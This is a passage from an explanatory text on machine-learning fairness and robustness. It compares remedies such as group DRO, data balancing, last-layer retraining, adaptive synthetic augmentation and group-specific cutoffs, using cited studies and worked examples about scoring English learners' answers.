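Training starts with equal weights for the groups. After each step, the program multiplies group $g$'s weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.8 and $\eta$ is 1, their weights go from 50/50 to about 35/65. (Developers use a much smaller $\eta$, so the weights shift gradually.)

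In the cutoff example, group DRO also settles at −0.5, where the two groups do equally well. It can't help in the version where English learners' good and weak answers are harder to tell apart. The weights shift toward English learners, but a cutoff of 0 is already best for them, so their error rate stays at 30.9%. Group DRO also does little once a network has memorised its training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, who proposed the method for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), therefore combined it with stronger regularisation, meaning restrictions that make memorising harder.

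In last-layer retraining, the developer fine-tunes a network in the ordinary way, then refits only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each cell. This takes little compute and reduces the weight on a misleading feature. But with ten examples per cell, the developer would have only 40 answers to fit the 1,536 last-layer weights of a two-label BERT scorer.

The remedies need different amounts of information about groups:

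| Remedy | Group labels needed for training | Group needed for each new case |
|---|---|---|
| Equalising labels | None | No |
| Equalising groups or cells | Every training example | No |
| Group DRO | Every training example | No |
| Last-layer retraining | The balanced set only | No |
| Separate cutoffs | A set for choosing the cutoffs | Yes |

Checking whether any of them worked requires group labels for the test data too.

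### Balancing the labels when groups are unknown

Idrissi and colleagues argued for simple methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022). They found that balancing the classes, which requires no group information, could greatly improve worst-group accuracy on some datasets. Repeating examples worked well, but only after extensive tuning that used group labels. They advised against dropping data to balance the classes.

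LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested the same techniques with standard settings. They fine-tuned the image network ConvNeXt-V2 on Waterbirds and on recognising blond hair in CelebA, and fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments. The more common label outnumbered the other by 3.3 to 1 in Waterbirds, 5.7 to 1 in CelebA and 7.9 to 1 in CivilComments. They balanced the labels by dropping, repeating or reweighting examples, and trained until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly.

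With both repeating and reweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed as training continued, and could end up no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks memorised the smallest group within the rarer label, such as blond men, because training used those few examples so heavily.

With the ordinary average loss, by contrast, BERT kept improving on minority examples after its average accuracy levelled off. The right length of training therefore depends on the remedy. Carefully tuned early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse, but tuning it for the worst group requires a validation set with group labels. The runs were also unusually long (about three times the normal number of steps on CelebA), so a shorter run might lose less accuracy.

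### When dropping data helps

Dropping data to equalise the labels raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA and lowered it on Waterbirds. The difference comes from which cells lose examples:

| Waterbirds training images | Before | After dropping landbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds over land | 3,498 | 1,057 |
| Landbirds over water | 184 | 56 |
| Waterbirds over land | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbirds over water | 1,057 | 1,057 |

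Landbirds are the more common label, so balancing the classes means randomly dropping landbird images, which removes more than two thirds of the already scarce images of landbirds over water. The background still matches the bird in 95% of the remaining images, so it is as reliable a shortcut as before, and the network has fewer counterexamples.

In CelebA, the more common label is "not blond", which has nearly equal numbers of men and women. Of the four combinations of label and gender, only blond men form a small group. Dropping non-blond people to balance the labels keeps every blond man and more than triples their share of the data. So a developer should check for a small group within the more common label before dropping data.

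LaBonte and colleagues also tried a mixture of dropping and repeating. They first dropped examples until the commoner label outnumbered the rarer one by a smaller ratio, such as 3 to 1, then sampled both labels equally often. This uses more of the commoner label than dropping alone, and repeats the rarer label less than repetition alone. The best settings were:

| Dataset | Best method | Worst-group accuracy |
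|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Mixture, 2 to 1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | Dropping only | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | Mixture, 3 to 1 | 77.6% |

They chose the method and ratio using group information. But choosing by accuracy on the worse-classified label, which needs no group information, led to the same choices on all three datasets. So the mixture is practical for a developer who doesn't know the groups, provided the labels are uneven. It would do almost nothing for the 1,000 science answers, where the labels are already nearly equal in number.

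### Model size and variation within small cells

The choice of balancing method also helps explain the mixed evidence on model size. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million weights. With suitable balancing, larger networks usually had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 percentage points among networks that fitted all the training data and 40 points among those that did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, extra size made little difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it, most severely on CivilComments.

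They also repeated an earlier study of ResNet image networks with balanced labels. On Waterbirds, increasing model size helped much more than before. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy substantially but did not change the effect of model size. A larger model is therefore not a substitute for balancing, and may not help even when the balancing is suitable.

Some gaps remained after balancing, and LaBonte and colleagues looked for a cause in the representation. For each cell, they measured the variance of the features in the direction where that cell's examples vary most. This is the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, of the cell's covariance matrix. They then compared the smaller and larger cells that share a label $y$:

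$$\rho(y) = \frac{\lambda_1(\text{smaller cell})}{\lambda_1(\text{larger cell})}$$

The ratio was at least 1 for every label on all four datasets, except in one training run on CelebA. The label with the highest ratio usually also had the largest accuracy gap.

When two cells have the same average, the one with more variation can still have more errors. Suppose the average example in each cell is one unit from the decision boundary, on the correct side. If the distances are normally distributed, 15.9% of examples fall on the wrong side when the standard deviation is 1, and 25.2% do when it is 1.5. But the direction of greatest variation may not point toward the boundary, and the cell with the most variation was not always the least accurate one. Estimates of the largest variance also tend to be too high when a cell has few examples, which may account for part of the pattern. LaBonte and colleagues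 did not test whether reducing the variation would narrow the gaps.

### Last-layer retraining on two tasks

Later experiments show that the best remedy for one task can be among the worst for another. Ravuru and Srivastava compared remedies on MultiNLI, where a classifier judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They divided the test pairs by label and by whether the second sentence contained one of a few negation words, such as "no" or "never". These groups are linguistic, not demographic, so the results can't show how the remedies would affect any group of people. On CivilComments, they used the 16 combinations of identity and label described earlier. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs:

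| | BERT, MultiNLI | RoBERTa, MultiNLI | BERT, CivilComments | RoBERTa, CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 71.3% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 37.9% | 70.9% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Balanced retraining of the whole network | 68.6% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| SCER | 73.9% | 77.0% | 67.1% | 67.6% |

SCER, the best method for BERT on MultiNLI, penalises the model for relying on directions in its representation that are linked to an unwanted feature. It also trains the model to reduce the worst group's error. Last-layer retraining was the best method for both models on CivilComments, but it lowered BERT's score on MultiNLI by 24 points.

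Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a frozen network already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so refitting the last layer can correct the weight given to identity words. The misleading patterns in MultiNLI are spread across three labels, and a new last layer is too limited to correct them. RoBERTa lost almost nothing on MultiNLI, so the representation matters as well as the task.

The hardest MultiNLI cell had only 87 test pairs. BERT classified about 54 correctly with ordinary training and 33 after last-layer retraining, a large difference even for such a small cell. Differences among the best methods are less certain. One method trains BERT alongside a simple model given only the unwanted features, so BERT gains less from learning them too. It reached 73.2% on MultiNLI, less than one test pair behind SCER.

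SCER also had an advantage on MultiNLI, because its training used the same negation marker that defined the test cells. The last-layer method used data balanced on nine surface patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava had found automatically. On HANS, a test of the word-overlap shortcut, SCER raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 59.6%, while the method with the simple model reached 65.0%.

The results of last-layer retraining also depend on how it is done. When Ravuru and Srivastava followed the original procedure by Kirichenko and colleagues, BERT's overall accuracy on MultiNLI ranged from 51.5% to 79.7% across three random seeds, so a developer who ran it once could have reached very different conclusions about the method depending on the seed.

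On CivilComments, the automatically discovered patterns replaced hand-made identity labels. Ravuru and Srivastava say that their 71.8% matches the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with such labels. But according to LaBonte and colleagues, the Kirichenko study used four cells, with all identities combined, while Ravuru and Srivastava used 16, so the figures don't directly show whether the discovered patterns work as well as identity labels. Their method does clearly improve on ordinary training, and it lowered average accuracy only from 92.6% to 91.0%.

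### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Reweighting can reduce one kind of error by increasing another. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, fine-tuned six language models to detect texts that express bias against people on any of nine grounds, such as race, religion or age. The groups here are the people the texts target, not the authors. The researchers reweighted the loss to offset differences in how often each ground appeared, and to offset the imbalance between biased and unbiased texts. Four of the models show the range of results:

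| | Biased texts missed, ordinary loss | Biased texts missed, reweighted | Unbiased texts flagged, ordinary loss | Unbiased texts flagged, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 7.5% | 4.7% | 20.3% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.7% | 3.3% | 22.1% | 32.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 10.8% | 3.8% | 25.3% | 42.6% |
| GPT-2-large | 11.0% | 2.9% | 29.5% | 55.0% |

With reweighting, all six models missed fewer biased texts but flagged more unbiased ones. Reweighting also narrowed the differences in miss rate between the nine grounds, but could slightly widen the differences in false-positive rate.

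GPT-2-large's F1 score rose slightly after reweighting, from 89.4 to 89.8, even though the model flagged more harmless texts. This was partly because about 70% of the texts in the data were biased. If only 50 of every 1,000 comments on a platform were biased, the same error rates would mean about four fewer biased comments missed and 240 more harmless ones flagged. Whether reweighting is worthwhile therefore depends on how common biased comments are and what happens to a flagged comment.

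### When balanced data creates a new shortcut

Balancing can fail even when every cell has plenty of examples. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) analysed balancing using causal graphs, which are diagrams of which variables influence which. They found that in many cases balancing does not selectively remove the unwanted dependencies. Balancing can also interfere with other remedies, such as regularisation.

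An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a dataset has 100 answers from English learners and 900 from other pupils, and half of the answers in each group are good. Among the other pupils, half of the good answers and half of the weak ones are typed. Among English learners, 90% of the good answers are typed but only 10% of the weak ones, because the good and weak answers came from different schools. A rule that calls every typed answer good and every handwritten one weak would be right for 54% of the full dataset.

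If the developer drops 800 answers by other pupils to equalise the groups, all four cells have 50 answers. The typing rule is now right 70% of the time, because the smaller group's collection problem affects half of the data instead of a tenth. A table of groups and labels would not show this problem, because its counts are equal. Finding it requires knowing how the answers were collected, which is why Schrouff and colleagues advise considering the causal graph before balancing.

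### Choosing how much synthetic data to add

Ma and colleagues replace the goal of equal cells with a search for the amount of synthetic data that most reduces the true-positive gap. Their method, Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation, limits how much accuracy the developer gives up. In their simulations it works as follows:

1. Divide the real training data into three parts. Train on two parts plus synthetic examples, then measure the error rate and the true-positive gap on the third. Repeat so that each part serves once as the test.
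2. Starting with no synthetic data, try changing the amount in one cell at a time. Reject any change that makes the error rate more than one percentage point higher than it was with no synthetic data.
3. Accept the remaining change with the smallest gap, if it narrows the gap by more than 0.3 points, and repeat. If no change qualifies, try a wider range of nearby combinations, and stop if none of those qualifies either.

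The limit on lost accuracy matters because a classifier can have a small true-positive gap while giving high marks to many weak answers. In the cutoff example, a shared cutoff of −2 would give high marks to nearly all good answers in both groups, with a gap of only two percentage points. It would also give high marks to 84% of weak answers from other pupils and half of those from English learners.

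In the simulations, the training data had 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives from the larger group, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives from the smaller one. Ma and colleagues used logistic regression and created synthetic examples with SMOTE, which places new points between similar existing ones. They also ran a version that reweighted the cells instead. Averages over 200 runs were:

| | True-positive gap | Accuracy |
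|---|---|---|
| Original data | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Equal cells, reweighted | 23.6 points | 73.5% |
| Equal cells, SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
| Adaptive, reweighted | 16.7 points | 73.1% |
| Adaptive, SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |

Choosing the amounts adaptively narrowed the gap by about seven points with either SMOTE or reweighting. Switching from reweighting to SMOTE narrowed it by only about two. Most of the gain over equal cells therefore came from no longer aiming for equality, rather than from the synthetic examples.

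The accuracy figures come from a test set with equal numbers of examples in each cell, which probably favors balancing. They don't measure how much accuracy the remedies would lose in a population with the original mix. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on the original data may be more accurate there.

They also prove that equalising the cells with synthetic data narrows the true-positive gap if the conditions in their earlier theorems hold and the synthetic examples are realistic enough. The guaranteed improvement shrinks by an amount proportional to the square root of the generator's error, so poor synthetic data can cancel it out. The cells that need the most synthetic data count most toward that error, and they usually have the fewest real examples for the generator to imitate.

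Ma and colleagues also compared the two methods on real data, predicting reoffending from the COMPAS records with men and women as the groups. Over 100 random splits of the data, equal cells narrowed the average gap in true-positive rates, and the adaptive method narrowed it further, mostly with the first change it accepted.

Nobody has yet shown that these gains carry over to fine-tuned language models. The method needs enough real examples to measure the gap. With only ten good answers by English learners, each of the three parts would contain three or four, and one answer could change the measured true-positive rate by 25 points or more.

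### Separate cutoffs

In the two-group example, a shared cutoff forces a compromise between the groups, however the developer weights the data. Separate cutoffs of 0 for other pupils and −1 for English learners remove the need for one. Both groups then have a 15.9% error rate, and the scorer finds 84% of the good answers in each. Compared with the shared cutoff for a 90/10 mix, separate cutoffs lower English learners' error rate by nine percentage points without raising other pupils' error rate.

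This result depends on both groups having the same proportion of good answers. In the earlier version, where 10% of English learners' answers were good, the most accurate cutoff for English learners found 46% of their good answers. Lowering that cutoff to −1 would find 84%, the same share as for other pupils, but accuracy on English learners would fall from 93% to 84% because 16% of their many weak answers would now get high marks. A developer who uses separate cutoffs must therefore choose between aiming for accuracy and aiming for equal true-positive rates.

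Separate thresholds also can't make a classifier better at telling positives from negatives within a group, and poor separation was the problem with comments about race in Surana's toxicity experiment.

The main practical difficulty with separate cutoffs is that the scorer needs each pupil's group when it marks an answer. Schools record who is an English learner, but a moderation service rarely has a record of a commenter's dialect or race. It could estimate the group, but it would apply the wrong cutoff whenever a wrong estimate led it to use the other group's cutoff. Suppose the estimate is right 82% of the time, as with the race classifier that Aguirre and colleagues used, and its mistakes are unrelated to the quality of the answer. The error rate in the cutoff example would then be 17.7% for both groups. That is better for English learners than any shared cutoff that gives both groups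 the same error rate, but with a 90/10 mix, overall accuracy would be lower than with the best shared cutoff.

Two pupils could also hand in the same answer and get different marks. An answer with a score of −0.5 would get a high mark if an English learner wrote it and a low mark if anyone else did. A pupil whom the school reclassified as fluent would then face the stricter cutoff, even if their writing hadn't changed.

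The law may forbid separate cutoffs for this reason. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That ban doesn't cover school science tests, and English-learner status isn't on the list. But that status is closely linked to national origin, so a school would still need to check other discrimination rules. Collecting group data can also be difficult, because European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion and health.

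Rebalancing avoids some of these problems because it uses group labels only during training, and the finished classifier treats identical answers the same way. The approaches can also be combined. Ma and colleagues used their adaptive method with separate cutoffs and a limit on the true-positive gap. In their simulations, it was generally more accurate than equal cells at a similar gap. On the COMPAS data, equal cells followed by separate cutoffs sometimes did worse than separate cutoffs alone.

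### Levelling down

A gap can close because the better-served group gets worse results, which researchers call levelling down. In the cutoff example with a 90/10 mix, a developer could equalise the error rates by reversing 13% of other pupils' marks at random. Their error rate would rise from 15.9% to 24.8%, the same as for English learners, whose marks would not change.

No developer would do this deliberately, but a remedy that targets only the gap can have a similar effect. Sukumaran, Feizi and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, add a penalty to LoRA fine-tuning for differences in loss:

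$$J = L + \lambda\sum_g\left(L_g - \bar{L}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the simple average of the groups' losses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a classifier has losses of 0.2 and 0.8 on two groups that make up 95% and 5% of the data. Its average loss over all the data is 0.23, and the sum of squared differences from $\bar{L}$ is 0.18. A second classifier with a loss of 0.8 on both groups has an average loss of 0.80 and no penalty. When $\lambda$ is above about 3.2, the second classifier scores better on the training objective, although it is much worse for one group and no better for the other.

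Sukumaran and colleagues tested the penalty on image models with values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100. They acknowledge that equally poor results would satisfy the penalty, but they did not see this happen, and they note that the ordinary loss still rewards accuracy. In most of their experiments, the penalty improved both fairness and performance measures compared with plain LoRA, though it sometimes slightly reduced overall accuracy. They applied it to differences between image labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about groups of people.

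Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling down in computer vision*, found that existing fairness methods often caused levelling down, narrowing gaps between groups by making image classifiers less accurate for every group, even the most disadvantaged. The groups that had done best lost the most accuracy. Zietlow and colleagues argue that most of these methods suit simple models and should not be used with high-capacity networks.

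As the cutoff example shows, a simple model with one shared cutoff can lower English learners' error rate by raising other pupils'. A large network that already fits both groups' training examples may not be able to do this, because its remaining errors come from generalising badly to new examples. Making it less accurate for the larger group doesn't help it generalise better for the smaller one.

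Of the methods Zietlow and colleagues tested, only their own improved results for the disadvantaged groups. Like Ma and colleagues' method, it adjusts how much extra training data it creates.
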